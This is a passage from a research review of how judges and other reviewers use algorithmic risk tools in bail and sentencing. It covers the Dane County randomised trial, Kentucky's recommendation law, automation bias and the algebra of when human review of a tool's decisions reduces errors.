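|---|---|---|
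| Same choice as the recommendation | 659 (69.9%) | 716 (75.5%) |
| Recommendation was cash, judge chose signature bond | 195 (20.7%) | 162 (17.1%) |
| Recommendation was signature bond, judge chose cash | 89 (9.4%) | 70 (7.4%) |
| Total | 943 | 948 |

The judge made the same choice as the PSA about 70% of the time without seeing it, and seeing it raised this by less than six percentage points. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi give 70% as the rate at which judges followed the PSA when they had it, but in these counts it is the rate for cases where the judge did not have it. Most of the agreement between a judge and a tool may therefore come from cases where the judge would have made the same choice without it.

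To find out whether the printout made the judge more accurate, the researchers needed to know what each defendant would have done on a signature bond, but they could see this only for people who got one. Randomisation lets them compare the number of errors with and without the printout anyway. Suppose, in an invented example, that the judge decides 500 cases without the printout and gives 350 signature bonds, and 300 of those defendants come back to court. In another 500 cases with the printout, the judge gives 360 signature bonds and 310 defendants come back. Because cases were assigned at random, the two groups should contain about the same number of people who would return on a signature bond. The second group therefore has about ten fewer false positives, meaning people who would have returned but got cash bail, even though we don't know the total in either group. False negatives, the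 people who got a signature bond and didn't come back, can be counted directly, and there are 50 in each group.

In the real data, the printout made no statistically significant difference to either kind of error, whether the outcome was a missed hearing, a new arrest or a new violent arrest. The same was true when men, women, white defendants and non-white defendants were analyzed separately. The printout also did not clearly make the judge better at choosing which recommendations to override.

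Comparing the judge with the PSA alone is harder, since the PSA never decided a case by itself. When the PSA recommended cash bail and the judge gave a signature bond, the defendant's behaviour shows who was right. In the reverse case, nobody can tell what the defendant would have done on a signature bond, so the researchers had to allow for every possibility and could calculate only a range for the difference between the judge and the tool. But in the cases without the printout, the judge was more lenient than the PSA in 195 of the 284 disagreements, so the outcome needed to tell who was right was available for most of them.

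The results favour the judge. If the court had followed every recommendation, it would have imposed cash bail on substantially more people who would have stayed out of trouble without it, and the increase would have been especially large for non-white defendants. The estimates were too uncertain to show whether the judge or the recommendations produced more false negatives.

Whether this makes the judge better overall depends on how bad a false positive is compared with a false negative. For predicting missed hearings, the data favour the judge over the PSA if a false positive is at least 1.63 times as bad. For new violent arrests, the threshold is only 0.35. Below these thresholds, the data don't show which is better. The researchers tried weights from 0.01 to 100, and the data didn't favour the PSA at any of them.

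They also tested Llama 3, a language model that Meta released in April 2024. They told the model that it was a judge in Dane County, gave it the facts that go into the PSA, and asked it to choose between release and cash bail. It was harsher than the human judge and made more errors overall, mainly false positives. Llama 3 is far weaker than the models available at the end of 2026, so this result doesn't show how AI judges in general would perform. But a better model might not help much if it received the same short list of facts. In the mid-Atlantic city, a more advanced machine-learning model with the same inputs as the city's simple point scale would have reduced misconduct by only another 0.4 percentage points. A more interesting test would also give a current language model the police officer's account of the arrest.

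The trial's evidence is limited to 1,891 cases from one county, about 40% of those the full experiment enrolled. The judge also saw PSA printouts in half the cases for months and may have started to think in similar terms in the other half, which would hide some of the tool's effect.

### Why one study favours the tool and the other the judge

Override rates were similar in the two places. When given the printout, the Dane County judge overrode 48% of the recommendations for cash bail and 11% of those for a signature bond, compared with 54% of detention and 12% of release recommendations in the mid-Atlantic city. An override rate is therefore a poor measure of how good the overrides are.

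Much of the disagreement may come from the threshold. The mid-Atlantic study adjusted the tool's threshold to match each judge's release rate, while the Dane County comparison used the recommendations unchanged. The invented court from the first section, where 200 of 1,000 defendants would miss a hearing, shows how much this can matter. Suppose its judge detains 100 people, 35 of whom would have missed a hearing.

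| | People detained | False positives | False negatives | All errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Following the tool's recommendations | 300 | 180 | 80 | 260 |
| The judge | 100 | 65 | 165 | 230 |
| Following the tool with a higher threshold | 100 | 55 | 155 | 210 |

The judge makes 30 fewer errors than the recommendations would, so a study like the one in Dane County would favour the judge. But the judge is worse than the tool at identifying risky people, and makes 20 more errors than it would at the same detention rate. A study like the mid-Atlantic one would therefore favour the tool, and both studies would be correct.

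The real figures suggest that the Dane County judge may have been correcting mostly a policy that was too harsh. In the cases without the printout, the PSA recommended cash bail for 36% of defendants and the judge imposed it on 25%. In the mid-Atlantic city, the tool and the judges were about equally strict. The tool recommended detention for 15% of defendants, and the judges detained 17%. The PSA might have done much better against the Dane County judge if the county had set a more lenient threshold, which could have fixed the policy for everybody at once.

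The threshold also explains why the weight of each error matters in one study and not in the other. When a judge and a tool detain the same number of people, each extra false negative comes with one extra false positive, as the last two rows of the table show, so whichever makes fewer of one error makes fewer of both. If one is stricter, someone has to decide how many unnecessary cash bails are as bad as one missed hearing before saying which does better.

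The tools and outcomes also differed. The mid-Atlantic city built its tool from local cases and updated it several times, while the PSA's developers used cases from many places. The mid-Atlantic study counted any missed hearing or new arrest as misconduct, whereas Ben-Michael and colleagues looked at each outcome separately. The harsher decision in Dane County was cash bail, which some defendants pay before going home. After a false positive there, a defendant may pay a few hundred dollars rather than spend weeks in jail, so a simple count of false positives may make the PSA look more harmful than it would be.

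The Dane County judge had the police account of each arrest and sometimes heard from the lawyers, while the mid-Atlantic judges mostly decided from a printed report. If reviewers' advantage comes from information the tool lacks, judges who decide before the hearing lose much of that advantage. Some mid-Atlantic judges still beat the tool under those conditions, and it would be useful to know how the others would have done with more time and a fuller file.

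### Sentencing in Virginia

At a bail hearing, a judge's main task is to predict, but at sentencing a judge also considers what the offender deserves and whether the sentence will deter others.

Virginia introduced a risk tool for sentencing in 2003, mainly to keep more low-risk offenders out of prison. In a 2024 study that Dyevre and Shahvaroughi review, the economists Megan Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac found that judges often departed from the tool's advice, and that its influence on sentences shrank over time. An offender's age, marital status and employment helped predict more lenient departures. Race also predicted departures, with Black offenders receiving longer sentences.

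Some of these departures may have been deliberate choices about what is fair. A judge may think that a 19-year-old deserves less blame than a 40-year-old for the same crime, even though young people reoffend more. Or a judge may not want someone to lose a job. There is no comparable reason in sentencing law for treating Black offenders more harshly, and Dyevre and Shahvaroughi think this harsher treatment may reflect bias against people outside the judge's own group.

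Stevenson and Doleac also simulated what would have happened if judges had always followed the tool's recommendations to keep people out of prison. In the simulation, fewer people went to prison and sentences were shorter, but reoffending was slightly higher. So whether the judges corrected errors or added them by departing from the recommendations depends on the goal. Their departures worked against the legislature's goal for the tool, but may have prevented a few crimes.

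The simulation is rougher than the estimates from the bail studies because it assumes that people in prison would have reoffended at the same rate as released people with the same score. If judges had good private reasons for imprisoning the people they did, the true increase in crime would have been larger. If Virginia's judges were like most of those in the mid-Atlantic city, whose private information made their decisions worse, the increase would have been smaller, and possibly zero.

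### The wider evidence

The findings of other research mostly fall between those of the two bail studies. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe work by the economist Ashesh Rambachan, who estimates that at least 20% of New York City judges make systematic mistakes in predicting defendants' misconduct when they decide bail. Letting an algorithm take over the decisions where judges make these mistakes would improve the results, but letting it take over all the decisions might not, depending on how much weight one gives each type of error.

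Laboratory experiments suggest that people make limited use of a tool's advice. In one that the review covers, participants changed their prediction in only 7% of cases after seeing an algorithm's. In another, people with the algorithm's advice predicted more accurately than people without it, but still significantly less accurately than the algorithm. A typical judge in the mid-Atlantic city might fit the same pattern, although nobody there could compare the judges with and without the tool. Following the advice more often doesn't guarantee better results. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, found that just before the vote, judges facing re-election were much more likely to follow recommendations to detain, but misconduct changed little.

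An older meta-analysis of 22 observational studies, which the review also covers, had more favorable results, with risk tools in courts associated with less incarceration and slightly less reoffending. But more than half of the studies had a serious risk of bias, and the meta-analysis rated the evidence as weak. Courts often adopt a risk tool as part of a larger reform, so a simple before-and-after comparison will also attribute the effects of the other changes to the tool.

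Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that risk tools have so far had "at most modest effects" on pretrial and sentencing decisions. They give particular weight to the Dane County trial because it was the first randomised field trial of such a tool in court and had a reasonable number of cases. They see little sign that judges rely too heavily on the tools, and note that the evidence doesn't show whether more advanced tools would have larger effects.

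Their conclusion is about the effect of giving judges a tool. Whether a judge improves on the tool alone is a separate question, and it is much harder to study because a person made the final decision in all of these courts. The mid-Atlantic study has the best evidence on this so far, and there the answer depended heavily on which judge a defendant got.

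## Why do reviewers defer to the machine, or override it for bad reasons?

Suppose a tool recommends cash bail for a shoplifter, and three judges impose it. The court record looks the same in all three cases, but the judges' reasons differ. One is busy and doesn't look past the recommendation. Another reads the file and agrees. The third thinks the man would return to court without it, but worries about the headlines if he fails to appear and the file shows that the judge ignored the tool's warning.

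The busy judge shows automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. Other people show algorithm aversion, a reluctance to use a tool's advice, perhaps because they once saw it make a bad mistake. The worried judge may have a sound view of the tool and still follow it for self-protection. These causes need different remedies, since more time with the file might help the busy judge but would do little for the worried one.

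### Recommendations and blame in Kentucky

The best evidence on blame comes from a change in Kentucky's bail law. Within 24 hours of a defendant's being booked into jail, a court employee would phone a judge and describe the defendant and the alleged offence, and the judge would decide on bail in a few minutes. The employee could also mention the result of the state's risk tool, a checklist that gave each defendant up to 24 points. Judges heard only the risk level: low (0 to 5 points), moderate (6 to 13) or high (14 or more).

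In June 2011 a new law recommended that judges release low- and moderate-risk defendants without requiring money. It recommended nothing for high-risk defendants and left the scoring unchanged. A judge could override the recommendation by giving a reason over the phone, which could be as brief as "flight risk".

The legislature was asking for a big change. About 90% of cases were low or moderate risk, but judges had been granting bail without requiring money in only 32%. To match what judges were already doing, the recommendation would have had to stop at a score of 3 instead of 13.

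Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, uses about 131,000 cases from March 2011 to June 2013 to separate the effect of the recommendation from that of the score. The share of low- and moderate-risk defendants who got bail without money rose by 15 percentage points, from 31%, relative to the trend for high-risk defendants. Judges still overrode the recommendation in roughly half of the cases it covered, so frequent overrides don't show that a tool has little influence.

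Albright then looks at cases close to the line between moderate and high risk. A defendant with 13 points and one with 14 are almost equally risky, but after June 2011 only the first came with a recommendation. The first was also labeled "moderate" instead of "high", and was less likely to have an earlier felony conviction. Both of these differences existed before the law, so Albright subtracts the earlier gap in leniency from the later one.

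| Line between risk levels | Gap in bail without money before the law | Gap after the law |
|---|---|---|
| Moderate and high (the recommendation stops here) | 6.5 points | 12.7 points |
| Low and moderate (same recommendation on both sides) | 7.9 points | 9.9 points |

At the moderate–high line, the gap grew by 6.2 percentage points. The recommendation may not account for all of that growth, because the law also required the employee to report the risk level, which had been optional. The other line helps to measure the effect of required reporting, because crossing it changes the level but not the recommendation. The gap there before the law was about 80% of the gap afterwards, which suggests that judges were already using the levels in about 80% of cases. After allowing for the other 20%, Albright estimates that the recommendation itself added between 4.6 and 6.2 points. This is a rise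 of 30 to 40% relative to the 16% of defendants just above the moderate–high line who got bail without money.

Another check uses people charged with misdemeanors who had no risk factors. Any judge could see that they were low risk, so the judge learned nothing new from hearing the risk level. Their chance of bail without money still rose by about 15 percentage points, from 66%.

The recommendations made a difference even to judges who already knew the risk level, which they should not have done if they worked only by informing judges about risk. Albright's explanation is that a recommendation reduces the harm a mistake does to the judge. Only a bad release is visible as a mistake, and a recommendation to release partly protects the judge from blame. Albright told McKay (2025), in *Who decides?*, that "some of the blame for a lenient choice may go to the legislature".

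Albright sets this out as a simple model, illustrated here with invented numbers. Suppose a judge counts the blame for a bad release as 10 units of harm and keeping someone in jail as 2, and 40% of people given money bail can't pay it. By the judge's count, money bail then does 0.8 units of harm on average (40% of 2). The model assumes the judge isn't blamed if a defendant pays and then offends, because the judge's harshness looks justified. The expected harm from release without money bail is 10 units times the chance of misconduct. This is more than 0.8 whenever that chance is above 8%, so the judge demands money from everyone above that cutoff. If a recommendation to release halves the blame, the cutoff doubles to 16%, and a defendant with a 12% risk is released without paying, even though nobody's estimate of the risk has changed.

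The same reasoning applies in reverse when a tool recommends detention. Albright quotes a school therapist on ignoring an algorithm's warning about a patient: "you're just going to let them go?"

The study gives convincing evidence that the recommendation changed decisions, but weaker evidence about why. Some judges may have followed it because it came from the state legislature and they thought a statute deserved respect. The study also has less than three months of data from before the law, so its estimates of the earlier gaps are imprecise. It measures how judges set bail, but doesn't test whether the additional lenient decisions were good.

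### Judges who are up for re-election

If judges defer to a tool to avoid blame, they should follow it more when voters are watching. Angelova and colleagues found that judges in competitive partisan races followed recommendations to detain much more often just before an election, then returned to normal shortly after the vote. Judges who had come to trust the tool would presumably have kept following it as often, so the pattern looks more like self-protection.

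Misconduct hardly changed, and the researchers conclude that this kind of scrutiny doesn't make judges use the tool more effectively. However, even well-chosen detentions might barely affect the overall rate. Suppose a tool recommends detention for 150 of every 1,000 defendants, about the share in the mid-Atlantic city. If judges detained 15 more of those 150 than usual, and 6 of the 15 would have committed misconduct, the court would prevent 6 incidents per 1,000 defendants while jailing 9 people unnecessarily. A study could easily miss a change that small. The result therefore doesn't prove that the additional detentions were mistakes, although it shows no clear gain in safety from them.

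### Overseeing a discriminatory tool

Reviewers can also follow or reject advice because of their own preferences about people. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested whether professionals would correct a tool that discriminates. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, describes the experiment, and the Centre published a full report, *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination*, in 2025.

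The researchers first had 528 people in Italy and Germany do two tasks. In one, they added up numbers for five minutes. In the other, they received a loan, which tripled in value, and chose how much to pay back. The researchers then trained models to predict who would do well. The "generic" models used gender and nationality, among other facts, and favoured men and, less strongly, Germans. The "fair" models left out gender and nationality.

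Next, 1,411 human resources and banking professionals each saw 12 pairs of applicants and chose which one in each pair to hire or lend to. They earned money according to how one of their chosen applicants had performed. A third of them had no tool, a third had the fair one and a third had the generic one. Those with the generic tool knew that it used gender and nationality, and that relying on it might lead them to discriminate. The screen also showed how each fact about an applicant had affected the applicant's grade.

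The professionals were no more likely to follow the fair tool than the discriminatory one, and they didn't follow either very closely. Even when a tool graded one applicant two steps above the other, the professionals chose the higher-graded one only about 55% of the time. Most of them would have earned more by always following the advice.

The tools still affected who got chosen. Without a tool, the professionals favoured women and Germans. With the fair tool, they still favoured Germans but no longer favoured women. With the generic tool, they discriminated against women and Italians. A tool that slightly influences every decision in the same direction can change the overall result, even when reviewers reject a large share of its recommendations.

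Gaudeul and colleagues describe this as algorithm aversion rather than automation bias, and say that professionals overrode the fair tool to suit their own preferences. But the professionals' stated preferences affected their choices by about the same amount whether they had a fair tool, a generic tool or none, so the fair tool didn't stop them from discriminating, but it didn't give them a new way to do so either.

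The experiment also gave the professionals a reason to accept discrimination, because they were paid for performance and the generic models predicted performance more accurately. This incentive may be realistic, since participants said in follow-up interviews that they represented their employer's perspective and showed little willingness to challenge its guidelines.

Judges also seem to override risk tools selectively. According to a Montreal AI Ethics Institute summary of research on judges' resistance to these tools, Kentucky judges ignored lenient recommendations more often for Black defendants than for similar white ones, and the reform didn't increase releases overall. The finding about releases can be consistent with Albright's results, because she counted bail without money at the first decision, and some people given money bail pay it and go home.

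### Distrust in words and in practice

There is much less field evidence about judges who stop trusting a tool after seeing it fail. The mistakes judges see are mostly bad releases, so they will tend to learn from experience to distrust recommendations for leniency, even if the tool makes more errors by being too harsh.

People's stated distrust of algorithms is also a poor guide to what they do. *Law Enforcement and Legal Professionals' Trust in Algorithms* (Kennedy, Tiede and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 1,019 Americans with experience in policing or law in late 2022, only about 3% of whom had been judges. Participants read short profiles of real defendants from Florida and estimated how likely each defendant was to commit another felony within two years. They then saw a second estimate and could change their own. The second estimate was the same whatever its stated source, but the researchers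 told some participants that it came from an algorithm, some from an experienced judge, and some from a survey of people like them.

In 79% of cases, participants moved less than halfway toward the advice. But they gave the algorithm's advice about 6% more weight than the judge's, and the judge's about 12% more than the survey's. One participant changed every estimate to match the algorithm's and then wrote that "Algorithms aren't super reliable for human behaviors". Another gave the advice no weight at all and then wrote that algorithms are good.

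People who seem to distrust machines may therefore often be confident in their own judgment, which also leads them to discount advice from colleagues. In a second experiment, about issuing warrants, the same participants relied on facial recognition more than on eyewitnesses or anonymous informants. In a third, about sentencing, they gave an algorithm about as much weight as they gave a judge, but relied most on prosecutors and experienced probation officers. None of these choices affected a real defendant, and nobody could blame a participant for a bad choice.

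### Is blind acceptance or frequent overriding the bigger problem?

Many legal writers fear that reviewers will accept whatever the machine produces. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite Hannah Ruschemeier and Lukas Hondrich's 2024 work on automation bias in public administration as an example, but they think the American court data should calm these fears. One reason is that the influence of Virginia's sentencing tool seemed to fade, according to the 2019 version of Stevenson and Doleac's *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*. The judges may have lost confidence in the tool, or gone back to sentencing as they thought right once the novelty wore off. The 2024 version suggests that the judges had objectives of their own.

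Judges in the mid-Atlantic city and Dane County did not accept every recommendation. They overrode about half of all recommendations to detain or to set cash bail. These overrides also suggest that fear of blame doesn't always determine what judges do, because releasing someone against a tool's advice is the riskiest choice for a judge's reputation.

But an override rate can't show whether reviewers catch wrong advice. To measure automation bias directly, researchers have to give people advice the researchers know is wrong, which would be unethical with real defendants. The Dane County trial may understate the effect of using a tool every day. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025) models a judge who becomes more responsive to recommendations as a larger share of cases come with one. If real judges behave this way, a trial that provides the printout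 in only half the cases will produce less deference than a full rollout. The judge's growing responsiveness is an assumption of the model, though, and the fading in Virginia suggests the opposite.

Workload is one of the conditions that make deference more likely. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi note that, in research on automation bias, workload and thinking style both affect how people respond to automated advice. But rushed judges can take shortcuts without a machine too. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe a 1975 study in which judges said they weighed many factors when setting bail but seemed to rely almost entirely on the prosecutor's recommendation. In a later experiment, a two-factor rule best accounted for the bail decisions of about three quarters of the participants. Deferring to a tool may therefore replace one shortcut with another, which is an improvement only if the new one is more accurate.

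Deference also depends on what reviewers must do to justify a departure from the machine's recommendation. A Kentucky judge only had to say a few words, whereas a hotline worker in Allegheny County needs a supervisor's approval to turn down a call with a high placement score. We should expect more deference in Allegheny County, especially from staff who have many calls waiting.

The reviewer's independence probably matters most. A judge with a secure post can ignore a tool for years, as many in Virginia seem to have done. A caseworker answers to a manager and has less freedom to do that, and the bank and human resources staff in the European experiment put their employer's interests first. Fears about blind acceptance are therefore more plausible for benefit offices and child-protection agencies than for courts, but nearly all the reassuring evidence comes from American judges.

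People outside government work under different pressures. In *Barriers to Adopting Predictive Algorithms*, Abrams, Collopy and colleagues (2026) gave public defenders software that predicts criminal sentences. They describe the experiment as a failure in some ways, and expect legal work to change more slowly than many people think.

Public opinion gives agencies a reason to keep a human reviewer. *Mitigating the judicial human–AI fairness gap* (Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments, with 7,651 participants, in which people saw decisions by an algorithm alone as less fair than decisions by a human. The gap disappeared when a human consulted the algorithm's recommendation and made the final decision.

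### Which remedies have researchers tested?

One remedy is to have reviewers record their own judgment before they see the tool's. In two simulated-court experiments, participants judged defendants and received advice from a supposed AI system either before or after giving their own view. Wrong advice made them less accurate, particularly when it came first. But people who have already committed to an answer may also resist good advice. Kennedy and colleagues' participants all gave their own estimate first, and most then moved less than halfway toward the advice. If most judges predict worse than the tool, as in the mid-Atlantic city, this remedy could add more errors than it removes.

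Another proposal is to require reviewers to give reasons for agreeing with a tool as well as for overriding it. Kentucky required a reason only for an override, which made agreement the easier choice. A rule that covered both would remove that difference, but neither Albright's study nor the Dane County trial tested one. Such a rule probably wouldn't make reviewers think much more if they could satisfy it with two words over the phone.

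In the European experiment, warnings and explanations did not stop the generic tool's advice from turning professionals' choices against women. The professionals knew that the tool could lead them to discriminate, and they could see how much weight it had given to gender. Many asked for clearer guidance on when to override it.

Training has had better results, though with a different kind of tool. In *Courts of Tomorrow*, Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash (2026) ran a field experiment with 1,559 trial judges in Pakistan. Some judges got JudgeGPT, an AI assistant for legal research and drafting, with training on how to use it. Others got the assistant with only a general course on technology and law, and a control group got the general course alone. The specific training raised use of the assistant fourfold over the general course. It also shifted use toward improving and summarising text and away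 from open-ended legal questions, where wrong answers are harder to spot. Courts with more of the specifically trained judges resolved more cases, and appeals fell slightly. So training can steer judges toward tasks where they can check the output. But JudgeGPT doesn't predict what a defendant will do, and a bail judge has no quick way to check a risk score.

Feedback might help with that. EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) recommends showing decision-makers data on their own performance and possible biases. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe laboratory studies in which ordinary people predicted reoffending without a tool's advice. In one, participants found out immediately whether each prediction was right and did relatively well. People did considerably worse in studies without this feedback. A bail judge waits months for the same information,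 and never gets it for people who stayed in jail.

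## Which cases should a person review, and when does review do more harm than good?

If a tool is rarely wrong, even a careful reviewer has few mistakes to find and many chances to add new ones. We can use simple algebra to work out when review adds more mistakes than it corrects.

### The break-even error rate

Call a decision wrong if it detains someone who would have come back to court, or releases someone who doesn't. Let *p* be the share of wrong decisions among those a person reviews, *d* the chance that the reviewer corrects a wrong one, and *f* the chance that the reviewer spoils a right one. For each decision, the reviewer removes *p* × *d* errors on average and adds (1 − *p*) × *f*. Review therefore reduces errors only if

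*p* × *d* > (1 − *p*) × *f*

Collecting the terms in *p* gives a break-even point that the error rate has to exceed:

*p* > *f* / (*f* + *d*)

Suppose a tool makes 10,000 decisions, 10% of them wrong, and people review them all and correct half of the errors. If the reviewers also change 5% of the right decisions to wrong ones, they fix 500 errors and introduce 450, so review barely helps. If they change 10%, they introduce 900 errors and review makes matters worse. Review reduces the total number of errors only when the tool's error rate is above a break-even point, which is 9.1% in the first case and 16.7% in the second.

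| Cases reviewed | Share wrong (*p*) | Right ones spoiled (*f*) | Errors corrected | Errors added | Net effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 10,000 | 10% | 5% | 500 | 450 | 50 fewer errors |
| All 10,000 | 10% | 10% | 500 | 900 | 400 more errors |
| 2,000 doubtful cases | 30% | 5% | 300 | 70 | 230 fewer errors |
| The other 8,000 | 5% | 5% | 200 | 380 | 180 more errors |

The last two rows split the cases in the first row into two groups. Reviewing the 8,000 safer cases cancels most of the gain from reviewing the 2,000 doubtful ones.

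Real values of *d* and *f* are hard to find, but data from the Allegheny County hotline allow a rough estimate for one kind of error. Call workers there turned down 43% of the calls that the tool had flagged by mistake, and 34% of all flagged calls. If those figures stand in for *d* and *f*, the break-even point is about 44%. This probably understates how well the workers did, because some must have had good reasons for turning down a correctly flagged call.

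A reviewer with no skill overturns right and wrong decisions equally often, so *d* equals *f* and the break-even point is 50%. Often more than half of the flags are wrong, so even this reviewer can seem to help. In the invented court from the first section, 180 of the 300 flags were false positives. A judge who tossed a coin over each flag would correct 90 errors and add 60, a net gain of 30. But the court could remove 50 errors just by raising the threshold so that the tool flagged 100 people.

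### When the errors differ in cost

The formula so far counts every error equally. Let *A* be the harm from a false positive, *B* the harm from a false negative, and *k* the cost of a review. When a reviewer looks at someone the tool has flagged, a correction removes a false positive and a spoiled decision creates a false negative, so review is worthwhile only if

*p* × *d* × *A* > (1 − *p*) × *f* × *B* + *k*

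For someone the tool has passed, *A* and *B* change places.

Suppose the invented court considers a false positive three times as bad as a false negative, and its reviewers correct 50% of wrong decisions and spoil 5% of right ones. Ignoring the cost of review, reviewing flagged defendants does more good than harm if more than about 3% of the flags are wrong. For defendants the tool passes, the threshold is about 23%. In that court 60% of the flags are wrong but only 11% of the passes, so judges should review only the flags. A child-protection agency might instead consider a false negative three times as bad as a false positive, because a missed case can end in a child's death. The thresholds would then swap, and with the same error rates the agency should review both groups.

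The cost of review can also determine which cases a person should review. If each error does $1,000 of harm and each review costs $20, reviewing all 10,000 cases in the first row of the table costs $200,000 and prevents 50 errors, or $4,000 per error prevented. Reviewing only the doubtful cases costs $40,000 and prevents 230 errors, or about $174 per error prevented.

Review also causes delay. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues, 2026) studies a system that sends some of a language model's answers to a limited pool of experts. The best rule refers a case only when the expected harm from the model's error exceeds the burden of one more referral, including the longer wait for later cases. As the queue grows, a case should be more doubtful before it is referred. In a bail court, people may be in jail while their cases wait for review. The rule assumes that the experts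 are always right, so it overstates the benefit of review.

### How to find the doubtful cases

One way to choose cases for review is to refer people whose scores are near the threshold. Suppose a court detains anyone with a predicted risk above 20%, which makes sense if it considers a missed hearing four times as bad as an unnecessary detention. For a defendant at 21%, the expected harm is 0.79 from detention and 0.84 from release, so a mistaken override adds only 0.05. For a defendant at 60%, the expected harm is 0.40 from detention and 2.40 from release, so a mistaken override adds 2.00. A fact that halves the risk would also change the right decision for the first defendant but not for the second.

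Unusual inputs are another reason to refer a case. A defendant who has just moved to the county may have a blank local record, which a tool will score as a clean one. The score may be far from any threshold, so a court would have to check the record itself for gaps.

A court can also choose which cases a person reviews by what is at stake. Manchanda and colleagues describe how Harris County does this without a model. Under its bail settlement, the county automatically releases people charged with less serious misdemeanors. A listed set of more serious cases goes to a magistrate, who must find clear and convincing evidence of a risk of flight or a danger to the public before imposing a secured bond.

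All of these methods assume that reviewers will do as well on selected cases as on ordinary ones, which may not be true. Someone with 2,000 files can spend longer on each than someone with 10,000, so *d* might rise. But telling reviewers that a case is doubtful may also make them more willing to overturn the prediction, whether or not it is correct. *A Causal Framework for Evaluating Deferring Systems* (Palomba, Pugnana and colleagues, 2024) mentions a study of people checking wildlife photographs in which the results depended on how the system told them that it had left the decision to them.

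### Training a model to refer cases

Sending a reviewer the cases where the model is least confident may not help, because the reviewer may find the same cases hard. Suppose the model and the reviewer are each right 60% of the time on one type of case, while on another the model is right 80% of the time and the reviewer 95%. The reviewer would be sent the first type, because the model is less confident about it, even though review would improve accuracy only on the second.

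Learning to defer, which Madras and colleagues introduced in 2018, is an attempt to solve this. The training process produces both a model and a rule for handing cases to a person. Leitão, Saleiro and colleagues (2022), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Decision-Making*, set out the objective, which is to minimise this sum over all the training cases:

(1 − *s*) × model's loss + *s* × (reviewer's loss + γ)

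Here *s* is 1 if the case goes to the reviewer and 0 if the model decides, and γ is a fixed penalty for each referral. The reviewer's loss is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. The model's loss is larger when it assigned a lower probability to what happened.

If both losses counted only mistakes, this would be the break-even rule applied to each case. The model is wrong with probability *p*, and a reviewer who starts from its answer is wrong with probability *p* × (1 − *d*) + (1 − *p*) × *f*. Review therefore lowers the probability of a mistake by *p* × *d* − (1 − *p*) × *f*, and a case is worth referring when that reduction exceeds γ. In the example above, with γ at 0.05, the first type of case stays with the model (a loss of 0.40, against 0.45 with the reviewer) and the second goes to the reviewer (a loss of 0.10, against 0.20 with the model).

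An agency with few staff can also require the model to handle a minimum share of the cases. The system then refers the cases where the person has the greatest advantage over the model. Palomba and colleagues suggest testing whether referral helps by comparing accuracy just above and just below the referral cutoff, where the cases should be nearly alike. Albright similarly compared Kentucky defendants on either side of a risk level.

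Leitão and colleagues doubt that learning to defer is practical for most workplaces. The method needs a human decision on every training case, including the easy ones that staff would not normally see. It also lets the model be inaccurate on the cases it refers, so its predictions there are useless as advice to the person reviewing those cases or as a fallback when staff are away.

### What the missing outcomes do to referral

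Selective labels are an even bigger obstacle in a bail court. Calculating the reviewer's loss during training requires knowing whether each past decision was right, and nobody knows that for the people whom judges detained.

Steging and Zbiegień (2026), in *Confronting Label Indeterminacy in Automated Bail Decisions*, used 90,732 court cases from Pennsylvania to compare five ways of handling detained defendants, since nobody knows whether they would have appeared in court if released. The first method recorded them as having appeared, which nearly all of them did because they were in custody. The second assumed that all of them would have failed to appear, and the third left them out. The fourth also left them out but gave more weight to released defendants who resembled them, and the fifth filled in each missing outcome from the most similar released defendants. The researchers trained three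 kinds of model on each version of the data. The choice of method changed the predictions more than the kind of model did, and each method depended on an assumption that nobody could check.

A court that used one of these models to choose doubtful cases would have the same problem. A defendant's case might count as doubtful under one assumption but not under another. Steging and Zbiegień add that a defendant has no way to contest an invented outcome.

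Another approach is to learn from the results of past actions without judging whether each decision was right. *Learning Complementary Policies for Human-AI Teams* (2023) gives the example of microloans, where a lender sees the profit or loss only at the interest rate it offered. A court could try this by counting every detention as equally harmful, but then detaining someone who was about to flee would count as no better than detaining someone who wasn't. Past decisions are also misleading if judges acted on facts missing from the data. *Confounding-Robust Policy Improvement with Human-AI Teams* (2023) proposes a referral system for this situation and proves, under its assumptions, that the system improves on both the human decisions and a policy that uses only the recorded facts.

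Recent experiments mostly use tasks with known answers. *No Need for Learning to Defer?* (2025) presents a referral method that needs no special training and competes with the trained methods while using about 3% of the expert labels they require. That would help an agency that can't afford to pay staff to decide thousands of extra cases. *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (2026) tested a system that learns which expert to ask, using experts whose strengths differed because the researchers had added errors to their labels. The system was better at matching pictures to experts than a rule that picked an expert at random whenever the model's confidence fell below 50%. The ten experts in *Learning To Defer To A Population With Limited Demonstrations* (2025) were entirely artificial, and each was perfect on certain types of image. No bail judge is perfect on any type of defendant,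 so these results are weak evidence of how well referral would work in court.

*System Switch* (2026) tested fast models that could hand difficult decisions in a game to a slower reasoning model. Handing over the decisions a model was least confident about worked better than handing over random ones only when its confidence was a good guide to its mistakes. Confidence was not a good guide for the two most accurate of the models that had no training on the task. An agency therefore has to test whether a model's confidence predicts its mistakes, separately from testing its accuracy.

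### Where New York judges made mistakes

An agency could also look for cases where people make predictable mistakes. Such mistakes are hard to identify because a judge who releases a risky defendant may know something reassuring or may be lenient. Rambachan (2024), in *Identifying Prediction Mistakes in Observational Data*, developed a test that allows for both possibilities.

Suppose a judge predicts risk accurately and releases everyone below a certain level. Whatever private information the judge has, the released members of any group should on average be below that level, and the detained members above it. If the released members of one group miss court more often than the detained members of another would have, the judge has ranked their risk wrongly.

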